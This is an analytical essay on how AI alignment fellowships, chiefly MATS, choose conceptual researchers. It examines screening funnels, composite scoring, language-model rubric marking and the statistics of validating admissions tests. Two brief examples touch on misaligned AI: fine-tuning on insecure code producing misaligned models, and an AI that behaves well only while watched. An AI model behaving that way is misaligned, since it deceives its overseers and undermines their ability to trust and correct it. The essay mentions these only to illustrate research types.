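# Selecting for conceptual research ability in alignment fellowship admissions

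## What conceptual research is and how fellowships choose applicants

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, including future systems far more capable than today's. Many people enter it through fellowships, which are funded programmes, usually ten to fourteen weeks long, in which newcomers carry out a research project mentored by an experienced researcher. Places are scarce; MATS, one of the main fellowships, accepts about 4–7% of applicants. Selectors must guess what research applicants will go on to do from a few hours of evidence about most of them, and a few weeks at best. This is difficult for any kind of research, and probably harder for conceptual research, where even experts may not know for years whether a piece of work was good.

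### Conceptual and empirical research

Conceptual research mainly produces definitions, arguments, theorems or ways of framing a problem, while empirical research mainly produces results from experiments on AI systems.

*Can we safely automate alignment research?* (Joe Carlsmith, 2025) gives, as one example of empirical work, an experiment in which Betley and colleagues trained language models on insecure code and found that the models became notably misaligned. Anyone who doubts this result can train one model on insecure code and another on secure code, then compare them. This takes days or weeks, and it can show that the researcher was wrong.

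Abram Demski's group at MATS studies when one "boundedly rational" learning process (MATS's term for one with limited computing power) should come to trust another, to clarify when people can justifiably trust an AI. A fellow might define trust between two learning algorithms, choose assumptions about what each can compute, and then prove that the weaker one does well to rely on the stronger under certain conditions. A competent mathematician can check the proof, but nobody can check the definition that way. The definition might miss an AI that behaves well only while people are watching, or no real system might meet the conditions. Researchers can discover these problems only by thinking and arguing about them.

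Carlsmith uses "conceptual" more narrowly. He sorts research by how people evaluate it, and he groups mathematics with the experimental sciences because mathematicians are good at agreeing on whether a proof is right. Einstein's theory of relativity would not count as conceptual research, since physicists could settle it with predictions and mathematics. The wider sense, which includes mathematical theory, fits fellowships better because MATS puts proofs and philosophy together in one Theory track. But the narrower sense identifies the part of a theory project that is hard to judge. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar distinction between "crisp" tasks, such as proving a result, where experts reliably agree on success, and "fuzzy" tasks, such as deciding what a paper implies, where reasonable experts may disagree; Demski's question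 involves both.

Scientists have often judged fuzzy questions badly. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, the medium through which light waves supposedly travelled. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted it without supporting evidence, and gave it up only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's work in 1905. They could correct the mistake because they could keep testing. In alignment, the most important test is whether a powerful system misbehaves once its developers release it, and nobody can safely run that test. This also hurts empirical researchers, who have to measure stand-ins such as honesty evaluations, though they can at least see whether those measurements change.

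Feedback on conceptual research is also slow compared with the length of a fellowship. Dovetail, a small group that studies the mathematics of goal-directed agents, runs a ten-week fellowship and estimates that people need about six weeks to learn enough to see how the concepts apply to the research problems. It says big results seem to take longer than ten weeks. MATS expects many Theory fellows to keep refining their results after the programme ends. So a fellowship may admit the right people and still have few results when it ends.

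However, admissions staff only need to know whether an applicant thinks well, not whether the applicant's conclusions are true. Carlsmith observes that philosophers often agree reasonably well on which work is best even when they disagree about the answers, though he still finds the remaining disagreement a reason for pessimism. He was writing about evaluating research done by AI systems, but admissions tests for conceptual applicants depend on the same kind of agreement between judges.

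### The fellowships, and who decides

MATS (now short for Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security) says its summer 2026 programme, which ran from June to August, had 120 places and 100 mentors. An autumn cohort followed, from 28 September to 4 December. MATS divides its work into broad research areas called tracks, such as Empirical and Theory, and each track into streams, each run by a mentor or team. Most applicants are empirical researchers. The Theory track includes Demski's stream and one at the Alignment Research Center, a Berkeley non-profit seeking a principled mathematical account of how neural networks produce their behaviour.

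PIBBSS has run since 2022 and recruits mainly doctoral and postdoctoral researchers from other fields, including mathematics, philosophy, neuroscience and evolutionary biology. It held a cohort in London in summer 2026 and scheduled another, of about 20 people, in Cape Town from November 2026 to February 2027. Iliad (2026) offers a fellowship in applied mathematics for alignment, with cohorts starting each month from September to December 2026. Dovetail's research is purely mathematical, and its 2026 fellowship had room for roughly four to six UK residents.

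In most of these programmes, the people who will supervise the work make the final choice. At PIBBSS, applicants develop a proposal and find a mentor over several rounds of interviews. Dovetail's two leaders interview applicants, pay them £200 to write a proposal, and then decide. Iliad's description suggests a more centralised choice, based on "estimated mathematical strength".

When mentors choose the fellows, people studying admissions can't treat every rejection as a sign of low ability, because a mentor can turn down a strong applicant for good reasons. *Report and retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship* gives the reasons for one earlier round of rejections. Some applicants knew too little mathematics, some had interests too far from the leader's own, and some were already too advanced for him to help.

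### How MATS chose its summer 2026 fellows

MATS reviewed applications centrally for the first time for its summer 2026 round. In earlier rounds, each stream largely reviewed its own applicants, though staff added a partial central review in the round just before that one.

In Stage 1, applicants described their background and motivation and picked one or more tracks. MATS said most people finished the form in one to two hours. A large language model then screened out applicants who clearly fell below a minimum standard and suggested streams for the rest.

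In Stage 2, a language model scored the remaining applicants against written rubrics. For the Empirical track, MATS combined these scores into one score covering research skills, technical execution and soft skills, and used it to decide who advanced.

In Stage 3, candidates applied to particular streams. Mentors read the applications, invited some people to interviews or work tests (set tasks that resemble the research), and drew up a ranked list. According to MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?*, 189 of the 2,203 applicants were ranked by at least one stream. Of those, 126 received offers and the other 63 went on the waiting list.

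MATS has since changed parts of this process. For the cohort that begins on 19 January 2027, every applicant takes a 20-minute reasoning test. Empirical applicants also take central assessments of research taste and technical skill. Theory applicants go straight from the general form to the streams, so their mentors have to do more of the assessment themselves. The final matching uses both the applicants' rankings of streams and the mentors' rankings of applicants.

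### The May 2026 analysis

The most complete figures on how well such a process works come from a set of 31 analyses generated on 10 May 2026 (MATS, 2026). The analyses are unsigned and hosted outside MATS's website, so MATS may not be their author. They draw on applications from five cohorts, mentors' ratings of fellows, alumni publications and an alumni survey to plan the autumn 2026 round.

The author almost certainly worked inside MATS or with its help, because the analyses use applicants' files and mentors' ratings. MATS's *Part B — 10.0 process & design questions* also credits someone called Sanyu with spotting a fault in the application form, and MATS's staff page *Sanyu Rajakumar* lists a programme manager of that name who runs admissions. An AI agent probably did much of the work. The method notes in MATS's *A1 — Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* mention "project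 memory" and a file called CLAUDE.md, where Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, looks for its instructions.

The text needs careful reading. On 10 May it described the summer programme as having just started, although it was due to start in June. It also says about 600 applicants reached Stage 3, while the funnel table gives 804 across all tracks and 638 for Empirical. Where the text and tables disagree, the tables are the safer guide. MATS's *Part A — Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* records a more serious near miss in the data. A software bug had silently emptied the column showing whom the streams ranked, but a check caught it before the main analysis began.

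These analyses would have limits even with perfect data. The main outcome for summer 2026 is whether a stream ranked an applicant, which measures whether mentors wanted the applicant but not how the applicant's research turned out. Mentors' ratings exist only for earlier cohorts, and each regression on them uses 55 to 67 fellows. With 31 analyses and no correction for multiple comparisons, some of the smaller findings are probably due to chance.

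There is even less evidence about conceptual research, because the composite score that most of the analyses examine was built for empirical applicants. Theory applicants also can't be cleanly separated from the rest, because applicants could tick several tracks. Of the applicants who received offers, 36 had ticked Theory and 107 had ticked Empirical. MATS made only 126 offers in all, so at least 17 of the 36 must have ticked Empirical too, and their offers may have come from empirical streams.

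### How to tell whether a test works

A selection signal is anything about an applicant that a fellowship uses to predict their later research, such as a test mark or a reference. A signal has predictive validity to the extent that people who score higher on it go on to do better work. To see how analysts measure this, suppose that ten applicants each take a work test marked out of 10. Suppose also, unrealistically, that the fellowship admits all ten and that mentors rate each person's research out of 10 at the end.

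| Applicant | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Test mark | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Later rating | 8 | 10 | 6 | 9 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

The Spearman correlation (written ρ) measures how far two rank orders agree. It is +1 if they are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and 0 if they are unrelated. For each applicant, take the difference d between their place on the test and their place in the ratings, and square it. With n people and no ties,

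ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1)).

The squared rank differences in the table add up to 22, so ρ = 1 − 132/990 = 0.87, which means the test put people in nearly the right order.

The AUC ("area under the curve") measures how well a test predicts a yes-or-no outcome. If a rating of 7 or more counts as a success, A, B, D and E succeeded and the other six did not, which makes 24 pairs of one success and one failure. The AUC is the share of these pairs in which the successful person had the higher test mark. This was true of 22 pairs, since C failed but outscored D and E, so the AUC is 22/24, or about 0.92. A test no better than chance would give about 0.5.

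Variance explained, or R², is the share of the variation in ratings that a straight-line prediction from the test marks accounts for. With a single predictor, it is the square of the ordinary correlation, which in this example equals the Spearman figure, so the test explains about 75% of the variance. Real applications explain much less. MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* used several application features at once to predict mentors' ratings, and these explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variance in three successive cohorts (though the accompanying text says under 25% for all three). These figures are probably too high, since a formula with several predictors and fewer than 70 people fits some of the noise.

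Now suppose that the fellowship admits only the top four, A to D, as a real one would. Their ratings are 8, 10, 6 and 9, an average of 8.25. The six rejected applicants would have averaged 3.7, and a random draw would be expected to average 5.5, so the test improved selection. But among the four admitted fellows, the Spearman correlation is exactly 0, and the test explains less than 1% of the variance. An analyst who saw only those four would call the test worthless and might well recommend dropping it.

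This is called range restriction. A correlation weakens when analysts can observe only people who already scored well. The four admitted applicants' marks range from 7 to 10 instead of from 1 to 10, and small gaps between strong applicants predict much less than large gaps between strong and weak ones. Fellowships can hardly avoid the problem, because mentors never get to rate the research of rejected applicants.

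The same effect appears in the MATS data. For predicting which empirical applicants streams would rank, the composite score had an AUC of 0.82 across all applicants and 0.68 among those who reached Stage 3. The higher figure is too high because MATS had used the composite to decide who advanced, so most low scorers could not be ranked. The lower figure probably understates how well the composite would sort the whole pool.

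A starker case comes from one empirical stream, run jointly by Anthropic and OpenAI, that set its own five-hour engineering test. MATS's *A8 — Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* compared the composite with the marks of the 87 people who completed the test and found a Spearman correlation of +0.05, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.17 to +0.26. All 87 had already passed several rounds of selection, and after that much filtering a correlation this low is possible whether or not the composite is useful. To find out, the stream would have had to give the test to some applicants with low composite scores as well.

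## Deciding what to select for and how to measure success

A fellowship can't tell whether its admissions tests work until it has decided what kind of researcher it wants and how it will later judge whether it found one. Programmes describe the conceptual researchers they want in some detail, but do much less to record whether they found them. The records MATS keeps are better suited to empirical work than to conceptual work.

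### What conceptual streams ask for

For its Theory track, MATS wants people who can direct their own research, reason formally with ease and write clearly about abstract ideas. It also asks for "serious mathematical maturity", which roughly means being comfortable with unfamiliar definitions and proofs, and for a willingness to persist with problems where finding the right formalisation is part of the work. Even excellent exam results are weak evidence of this willingness, because university exams mostly use problems that are already formalised. MATS cares less about an applicant's background than about evidence of hard formal work, ideally in writing that its mentors can read.

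One MATS stream in London, which looks for heuristic explanations of mathematical statements, requires the mathematical background of a strong undergraduate at a top-20 university. The ability to do productive research without formal problem statements is listed only as a preference. The mentor may care less about this ability, but it is also much harder to check, since a transcript shows whether someone has studied analysis but not whether they can find a problem of their own.

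Demski describes fit with his stream as roughly philosophical skill times mathematical skill. A philosopher with almost no mathematics would struggle to produce or evaluate proofs, and a mathematician with no philosophy might not see which assumptions and theorems are interesting. Multiplying the two favours balanced applicants. Someone with 9 out of 10 for philosophy and 1 for mathematics has the same total as someone with 5 for each, but a product of 9 rather than 25. Demski doesn't apply this strictly, and says either kind of lopsided applicant "could be an OK fit".

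An older MATS scheme covers every kind of researcher. Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues, in *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, set out three dimensions:

- Depth is a thorough understanding of one specialist field, with enough technical ability to do new research in it.
- Breadth is familiarity with the field's organisations and research agendas, plus a large toolbox of theorems and ideas from different areas.
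- Taste is good judgement about direction, including which questions to investigate, which assumptions to test and when to abandon a line of work.

Taste probably matters more in conceptual research than in empirical research, because theorists have no experimental results to show them that they chose a bad definition. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and concluded that taste was perhaps the most essential skill and the hardest to cultivate.

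### Connectors, Iterators and Amplifiers

In early 2024 MATS interviewed 31 senior people in AI safety about the talent they needed. *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (yams, Jones et al., 2024) reports the results and sorts researchers into three types. Connectors, such as Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, are strong conceptual thinkers who link theory to current experiments. Iterators, such as Ethan Perez of Anthropic, are strong experimenters who get results quickly and let each result guide the next experiment. Amplifiers know enough to do research but contribute most as managers and communicators.

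A Connector isn't quite the same as a conceptual researcher. Most Connectors can design and run experiments, which they choose using their own theoretical models. The interviews mainly concerned research on current kinds of AI systems, and yams and colleagues thought there were few openings for theorists working on anything else. Someone who spends a fellowship proving theorems about trust between learning algorithms may not fit any of the three types.

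The typology still matters because MATS used it to decide whom to admit. One of the main conclusions was to weight selection towards Iterators, who are easier to identify, train and place in jobs. Of two postdocs who have spent the same time in academia, the one with many more papers of equal quality is the better Iterator. There is no similarly simple way to identify Connectors. A few interviewees thought that measures of general intelligence, or even a programming test, would work, but the most common view was that it takes extended conversations with several experts, usually over weeks.

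Few organisations wanted another Connector. Small ones had usually formed around one Connector's ideas and needed people to carry them out. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because one commenter on the post objected that asking organisations this is a bit like asking companies how many chief executives they want. Demand may also be shifting. In the late-2025 interviews, organisations still preferred Iterators, but most of the technical ones expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more routine experimental work.

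Favouring people who are easy to identify has a further problem. Rocket and colleagues believed that a small number of very promising applicants account for most of a programme's expected impact. They also preferred rejecting a strong applicant to admitting a weak one, because mentors' time is scarce. These two ideas fit together reasonably well for Iterators. Connectors vary much more, as inexperienced ones contribute little and the best sometimes change the direction of the field. If that's right, missing a great Connector could be a much greater loss than wasting a place, and a cautious selector will tend to miss them.

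### The argument between Kidd and Habryka

In the comments on his late 2025 post *AI safety undervalues founders*, Ryan Kidd, who co-leads MATS, argued about the programme's selection with Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind the forum LessWrong. Kidd had written that AI safety could grow quickly without losing quality, because programmes like MATS can keep their standards high. Habryka replied that filtering gets harder as a field grows. He argued that people who feel they deserve a place will work to get past the filter, so almost every way of judging talent becomes less informative.

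Kidd answered that the bar at MATS had risen with every cohort for four years. Habryka thought it was obvious that the median participant had got worse, and said that half of recent fellows couldn't really explain, by the end, why AI might be an existential risk. He said recent participants might be better machine-learning researchers but were worse contributors to the field. Kidd thought the claim about half the fellows was wrong. He pointed out that MATS's acceptance rate had fallen from 33% in summer 2022 to 4.3% in summer 2025, and that mentor ratings, job placements and programming scores had all gone up.

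Habryka was right that the acceptance rate can't settle this. Suppose a test passes 80% of applicants who think deeply and 4% of everyone else, and the programme fills its places at random from those who pass. In an early round, 50 of 300 applicants are deep thinkers. In a later round, only 100 of 2,300 are. In the last row, the other applicants have also learned what the test rewards, and 8% of them pass.

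| Round | Deep thinkers who pass | Others who pass | Places | Deep thinkers admitted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 40 | 10 | 50 | 40 |
| Later | 80 | 88 | 100 | about 48 |
| Later, with applicants gaming the test | 80 | 176 | 100 | about 31 |

In both later rounds, the acceptance rate falls from 17% to 4% and the share of deep thinkers also falls. Their number still rises in the round without gaming, which is close to what Kidd thought had happened to Connectors at MATS, although he attributed their smaller share to a shift towards empirical mentors. In the round with gaming, their number falls too. Nobody in the exchange gave direct evidence of how much gaming goes on.

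Habryka was more interested in mentor ratings, but he guessed that they had risen because more mentors now wanted only machine-learning skill. Kidd said this was basically correct and saw it as a good thing. He added that even most of the technical mentors Habryka rated highly seemed to care mainly about research ability and to think fellows could learn strategy and taste on the job. Habryka agreed that people can often learn taste that way, but he was much less happy about recruiting people who don't seem to care about existential risk. He also doubted that "Connector" and "Iterator" were real types. They largely agreed that selection had moved towards people who are good at running experiments, but disagreed about whether that was a mistake.

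The mentor ratings show neither a steady rise nor a steady fall. MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* gives means of 7.20, 7.34 and 7.16 out of 10 for the three cohorts that finished before the exchange, and 7.52 for the next one. (Kidd may have had earlier cohorts in mind.) Different mentors rated different cohorts, so a flat average could hide a change in either direction. Habryka wanted to see each mentor's ratings over time, which would at least compare ratings from the same person, and MATS could probably produce that from data it already has.

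Someone who attended both the fourth and eighth cohorts remembered fewer deeply impressive people in the later one, and also fewer very incompetent people. This is one person's memory, but it's what one would expect if the selection process had got better at excluding weak applicants and no better at spotting unusual ones. Such a change would hurt conceptual research most.

A MATS mentor in the discussion raised a different worry, about what happens after admission. The mentor had once spent a three-month internship mostly sitting and thinking, which produced some blog posts and, the mentor believed, led to deeper thinking later. Fellows now have good career reasons not to do this, because a finished project that outsiders can easily judge helps them more. The mentor had started selecting people who would be happy just to think for the whole programme. Such fellows could easily look like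 failures by most of the outcome measures MATS collects.

### What mentor ratings can't separate

Mentors rate MATS fellows on domain skill, research execution, AI safety knowledge and mission alignment. If the four ratings varied independently, analysts could look for application features that predict one strength rather than another.

MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* checked this with principal component analysis, in which the first component is the weighted combination of ratings that captures the most variance between fellows. That component would capture about 25% of the variance if the four ratings were unrelated, and all of it if they were identical. In four successive cohorts of 76 to 106 fellows each, it captured 62%, 60%, 66% and 69%.

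This first combination weights all four ratings about equally, so it is close to a plain average, or a general score for how good a fellow is. If every pair of ratings has the same correlation r, the first combination's share of the variance is (1 + 3r)/4, so the figures put r between about 0.47 and 0.59.

The analysis attributes this to a halo effect, in which a mentor's overall impression of a fellow colours every specific rating. That may be right, but good researchers may also really be good at several things at once. One mentor's ratings can't distinguish these explanations, though ratings from two mentors who each judged different traits could. The second combination captured another 21–23% (the accompanying text wrongly says 10–15%), so the ratings contain something besides general quality. There is no particular reason to think this is conceptual ability, because none of the four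 headings covers that directly, and taste isn't among them. A theorist who found an important new question and an experimenter who ran a routine study very well might both get an 8.

Some of the people MATS interviewed in late 2025 wanted fellows to leave with a structured evaluation from their mentor, covering qualities such as taste, execution speed, communication and independence. These criteria suit a theory stream better, but the halo effect may well bias these ratings too if the same mentor gives all of them. Interviewees also said that a three-month project is often too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision.

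At MATS, reviewers also score a research plan that each fellow writes during the programme. MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* compared these scores with mentor ratings in three cohorts and found Spearman correlations of +0.23, +0.11 and +0.06. The correlations between plan scores and whether a fellow later published were +0.08, −0.03 and +0.04. With 72 to 100 fellows in each comparison, most of these correlations are indistinguishable from zero. MATS changed the scoring rubric between cohorts, and plan scores and mentor ratings may well reflect different real strengths. Either way, a programme that switched from one measure to another would count a largely different set of fellows as successes.

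### What publication counts miss

Publication counts look like a more objective measure because they don't depend on anyone's general impression of a fellow, but papers take time to appear. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* used a tracker covering 584 alumni entries. Of the alumni whose latest cohort was the sixth, which began in summer 2024, 57 of 75 had at least one tracked publication, compared with 12 of 87 from the ninth cohort, who had had only about six months to publish.

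Waiting helps with that, but two years may be enough for an experimental paper and too short for a new theoretical framework. MATS expects theory to take longer than empirical work. Counts also depend on which kinds of output are included. The Theory track allows fellows to finish with a conceptual write-up or a technical report. Part of its intended audience is the agent foundations community (researchers who study the mathematics of goal-directed agents), where a good idea may first appear as a forum post. Someone who counted only papers would give the post's author no credit, but would give full credit to a fellow who did competent work on a mentor's paper and had no part in the idea behind it.

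Citations are worse in some ways. Fewer people work on theory, so fewer can cite it, and raw counts will make a good theorist look weaker than an average experimenter in a crowded area. Even within theory, a citation shows only that other people used a framing, and they can use a wrong one for decades, as physicists did with the aether.

The milestones that MATS asked mentors about in 2024 have a similar slant, since a very good theorist might reach none of them. According to Rocket and colleagues, mentors thought that 77% of the 56 fellows they assessed could publish a first-author paper at a top conference, 41% could get a job offer from an AI company's safety team, and 16% could found a new research organisation.

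Yams and colleagues warned that putting much weight on Connectors' short-term output does them a disservice. If a fellowship measures success by papers produced within a year and adjusts admissions to get more of them, it will gradually stop admitting the people it says it wants for its theory streams.

### A worked measure for a theory stream

The best alternative is probably for experts to rate former fellows' writing some time after the programme ends, without knowing who wrote it. MATS has already used expert ratings to choose mentors. For its winter 2024–25 programme, it applied cut-offs at 5 and 7 out of 10 to advisers' ratings and read the advisers' notes in borderline cases.

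Suppose a theory programme follows 30 fellows from several cohorts and 30 applicants who narrowly missed a place after the final interviews. Including the near misses matters because of range restriction, and studies in other fields have included them. The National Research Council's *Evaluation of the Markey Scholars Program* (2006) compared 113 scholars from a biomedical fellowship with 127 unsuccessful candidates, using their CVs, grant records and citations.

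Two years after the programme, all 60 people send in their best piece of conceptual writing since they applied, which can be a paper, forum post or unpublished note of up to 15 pages. Staff remove names and acknowledgements and shuffle the pieces. Three experts who neither chose nor mentored any of the 60 then read every piece and give it two marks out of 10. The first is for whether the argument or proof works, given its assumptions. The second is for whether other researchers would do better work if they adopted the definition or framing. The experts should agree fairly well on the first mark. They will agree less on the second, which is closer to what the people running a theory stream want to know.

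That disagreement is the reason for using three experts. If the marks of any two experts correlate at r, the average of k experts has a reliability of kr / (1 + (k − 1)r), where 1 would mean no noise from the choice of experts. With r = 0.4, one expert has a reliability of 0.4 and three have 0.67. Noise in the marks also makes the admissions test look less predictive than it is, because the observed correlation is the true one multiplied by the square root of the reliability. If a work test has a true correlation of 0.4 with the quality of later writing, analysts should expect to see about 0.25 with one expert and 0.33 with three.

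Even then, 60 people is a small sample. An observed correlation of 0.33 would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.08 to 0.54. We could conclude that the test had some predictive value, but we couldn't rank it against a similar test. With a single expert, the lower end of the interval would be about zero.

Assuming two hours per reading and $150 an hour, the whole exercise would take 360 hours, or nine full working weeks, and cost $54,000. Experts' time may be a bigger problem than the money. The experts who could judge this writing are mostly people like MATS mentors, 95% of whom said in winter 2023–24 that taking on one more fellow would have meant less progress on their own projects. Rating only the 30 fellows would halve the cost, but the programme would again be studying only people it had already chosen.

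Some problems would remain whatever the budget. Conceptual alignment is a small field, so experts will sometimes recognise an author from the ideas. They should say when this happens, and analysts should check whether excluding those marks changes the result. Experts may also favour their own research agenda, which is a reason to pick three who disagree with one another. Rejected applicants have little reason to reply. Even among former fellows, MATS warns that those who answer its alumni survey tend to be the engaged and successful ones. The programme should decide beforehand how to treat people who reply that they have written nothing, and should count them separately from people who never reply.

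The fellows will also have had months of mentoring that the others missed, so a gap between the two groups would mix the effect of good selection with the effect of the fellowship. To judge an admissions test, analysts should calculate its correlation with the marks within each group and then combine the two correlations.

The delay is probably the most serious drawback. At two or three cohorts a year, the programme will have admitted four to six more by the time the marks arrive, perhaps using a test that doesn't work. To shorten the wait, it could have outside experts mark each fellow's final write-up as soon as the fellowship ends, using the same two questions. Two years later, it could compare those marks with the later ones. If they agree closely, the programme can use the early marks alone for later cohorts.

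## Screening written applications

Most fellowship applicants never reach a mentor, so reviewers see only their written application. Of the 2,203 people who applied to MATS for summer 2026, 804 reached mentors. MATS rejected the rest based on their background, publications and short answers, and a language model did most of the marking.

The model's first pass was lenient and removed only 212 people. MATS then scored the rest against detailed rubrics and cut another 1,187, so the rubrics' design mattered much more than the minimum standard. Other programmes have begun to mark applications this way. Aggarwal, Kobak and Howarter (2026) describe how Purdue University used OpenAI's models and a structured rubric to help assess about 1,200 statements of purpose for a summer research fellowship.

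For the cohort starting in January 2027, MATS asks applicants for two answers of about 200–600 words, and some tracks have up to three more questions. Applicants are not allowed to use a language model to write any part of the application. They also name two referees, whom MATS contacts only if the application progresses. MATS tells applicants that blog posts and open-source projects can count as evidence of research ability alongside publications, which helps theorists who have written good work but published little.

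### How the composite treats a theorist

The composite score for empirical applicants in 2026 combined five marks:

composite = 0.50 × research skills × relevance + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

technical execution = 0.50 × machine-learning engineering + 0.30 × software engineering + 0.20 × mathematics

Relevance is 1 if an applicant's experience directly matches the streams they applied to, 0.85 if it is adjacent and 0.60 if it is distant. When the weights are multiplied out, machine-learning engineering counts for 17.5% of the composite, software engineering for 10.5% and mathematics for 7%.

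Suppose a mathematician with no machine-learning experience ticks both Theory and Empirical. The composite runs from 0 to 4, and we can assume the marks used to calculate it do too. The applicant gets 3 for research skills (with adjacent relevance), 0 for machine-learning engineering, 1 for software engineering, 4 for mathematics and 3 for soft skills. The technical execution score is 0 + 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.1, and the composite is 1.275 + 0.385 + 0.45 = 2.11.

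MATS's *A4 — Did the special-advance pathways add value?* gives average composites of 2.46 for empirical applicants who reached the mentors and 1.78 for those rejected before that point. A theorist with a perfect mathematics mark would score about halfway between the two groups. An engineer with the same marks, except 4 for machine-learning engineering and 0 for mathematics, would score 2.53. The relevance multiplier could lower the theorist's composite further, to 1.74, if the language model rated their work on, say, ergodic theory as distant from the streams.

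MATS chose these weights by judgement. Its *A3 — Are the composite weights right?* worked out which weights would have best predicted mentors' choices among 480 empirical applicants, 65 of whom mentors ranked. The fitted weights were 57% for research skills, 23% for mathematics, 15% for software engineering, 5% for soft skills and zero for machine-learning engineering. The table applies three sets of weights to the two invented applicants.

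| Weights | Theorist | Engineer | AUC for being ranked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATS's own | 2.11 | 2.53 | 0.67 |
| Equal | 2.11 | 2.11 | 0.68 |
| Fitted to mentors' choices | 2.68 | 1.75 | 0.71 |

The AUCs are so close that the differences could easily be chance, and the 0.71 is inflated because the analysis tested those weights on the same people it had used to fit them. MATS reasonably concluded that its weights were good enough, and they are for the average applicant, who probably has fairly even marks. But when an applicant's marks are uneven, as theorists' often are, the choice of weights can decide whether a mentor reads the application.

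Mathematics also matters more to some empirical mentors than to others. In MATS's *A6 — Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles*, it was the strongest predictor of being ranked by the eight streams that study the inner workings of neural networks, but had almost no effect for the eleven that test AI systems for dangerous capabilities. The composite's weights can suit theory streams even less. MATS's *Stream overview* lists mathematical maturity as a requirement for the London stream on heuristic explanations and basic machine-learning engineering as optional, yet the composite gives the engineering two and a half times the weight of mathematics.

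MATS had already dealt with a similar problem for policy applicants by using a separate rubric, described in *B5 — Does the policy/governance rubric work?*, that replaced technical execution with analytical communication. The rubric's two composites predicted mentors' choices reasonably well, with AUCs of 0.71 and 0.75. The analyses contain no equivalent for Theory. It isn't clear how MATS screened people who ticked only Theory, though every applicant in the data has an empirical composite. A Theory rubric could plausibly replace technical execution with mathematics and clear writing about abstract ideas, both of which MATS says it wants for that track.

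### The Theory and Empirical funnels

The percentages below are shares of the previous stage.

| Stage | Ticked Theory | Ticked Empirical |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Applied | 687 | 1,683 |
| Passed the first screen | 600 (87%) | 1,592 (95%) |
| Reached mentors | 229 (38%) | 638 (40%) |
| Ranked by at least one stream | 75 (33%) | 147 (23%) |
| Received an offer | 36 (48%) | 107 (73%) |

In the table, Theory applicants had a higher pass rate than Empirical applicants at only one stage, although MATS writes in its commentary that they did at most stages. At that one stage, mentors ranked a third of the Theory applicants they saw, compared with under a quarter of the Empirical applicants. Theory applicants did slightly worse before that stage and much worse after it, and overall 5.2% of them got offers, compared with 6.4% of Empirical applicants.

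The low offer rate may just mean that theory mentors rank a lot of applicants. In MATS's *A7 — How well did the LLM's stream recommendations match actual rankings?*, Demski's stream ranked 13 of its 60 applicants, probably more than it could take. If so, mentors wanted more theorists than they had places for, and better screening wouldn't have changed that.

The two groups also overlap: at least 33 of the 75 ranked people in the Theory column had ticked Empirical too. *My MATS 11.0 application experience*, which covers the following round, describes an applicant who ticked both, thought this was typical of technical applicants, and ended up in an OpenAI safety stream. Someone like that counts as a success in both columns even if no theory mentor wanted them. MATS knows which streams ranked each person, so it could count the people whom theory streams chose, which would be a much better measure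 of how theorists fare.

### Whether the composite predicts mentors' choices

The composite's AUC for predicting who would be ranked was 0.82 across all empirical applicants (95% confidence interval 0.79 to 0.86) and 0.68 among those who reached mentors (0.63 to 0.72). MATS based the lower figure on 791 people, more than the 638 in the funnel, because it used a different record of who reached mentors.

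The pool contains 1,536 people whom no stream ranked, including 892 who never applied to a stream. The AUC of 0.82 is an average over pairs of one ranked and one unranked person, so we can split it by type of pair. The ranked person had the higher composite in 68% of pairs where the unranked person had reached the mentors, and must have had it in about 93% of pairs where the unranked person was one of the 892. Only the 68% reflects mentors' decisions, because the 93% mainly measures how consistently MATS applied its own cut-off.

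An AUC of 0.68 is useful for deciding which applications to read first, but it is much weaker grounds for leaving the rest unread. MATS's *B6 — How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?* recommends not reading applications below a fixed cut-off, around the 30th to 40th percentile of those who reached mentors, and says this would not drop anyone with a real chance. Its own table contradicts this, because mentors ranked 19% of the lowest tenth, 7% of the next, 30% of the third and 2% of the fourth. A cut-off at the 40th percentile would have removed 33 of the 130 ranked applicants in the table.

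Some of those low scorers got in by other routes, which gives a rough idea of whom the composite misses. MATS let through 118 extra people because the language model rated them as a good fit for particular streams, and mentors ranked 13 of them. Another 14 had trained with Neel Nanda, who researches the inner workings of neural networks and runs a separate selection process. They had failed the composite screen with an average score of 2.12, almost the same as the invented theorist's, and 8 were ranked anyway, possibly by Nanda. A score of 2.12 is therefore weak evidence against a particular person. It doesn't follow that half of all people with that score deserve a place, because a mentor who already knows someone has far better evidence than a form provides.

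The case for trusting the composite is even weaker for theory. Its AUC fell to 0.71 when MATS included applicants from every track. MATS's *D2 — How consistent are streams with the central composite?* found no clear sign that the two best-known theory streams ordered their lists by it.

### The language model's stream recommendations

For each stream a person applied to, the language model also gave one of four recommendations, from "strong advance" to "strong reject". Mentors could see these but didn't have to follow them.

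| Recommendation | Applications | Ranked by that stream | Share ranked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strong advance | 2,058 | 122 | 5.9% |
| Lean advance | 6,282 | 129 | 2.1% |
| Lean reject | 801 | 6 | 0.7% |
| Strong reject | 2 | 0 | 0% |

The model had recommended 97.7% of the applicants whom the stream went on to rank (recall). The stream ranked 3.0% of the applicants whom the model recommended (precision).

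Both figures are less striking than they look. The model recommended 91% of all applications, and choosing 91% at random would have given a recall of about 91%. Precision was bound to be very low because streams ranked only 257 of the 9,143 applications. Even if the model had included all 257 in the same number of recommendations, its precision would have been 3.1%.

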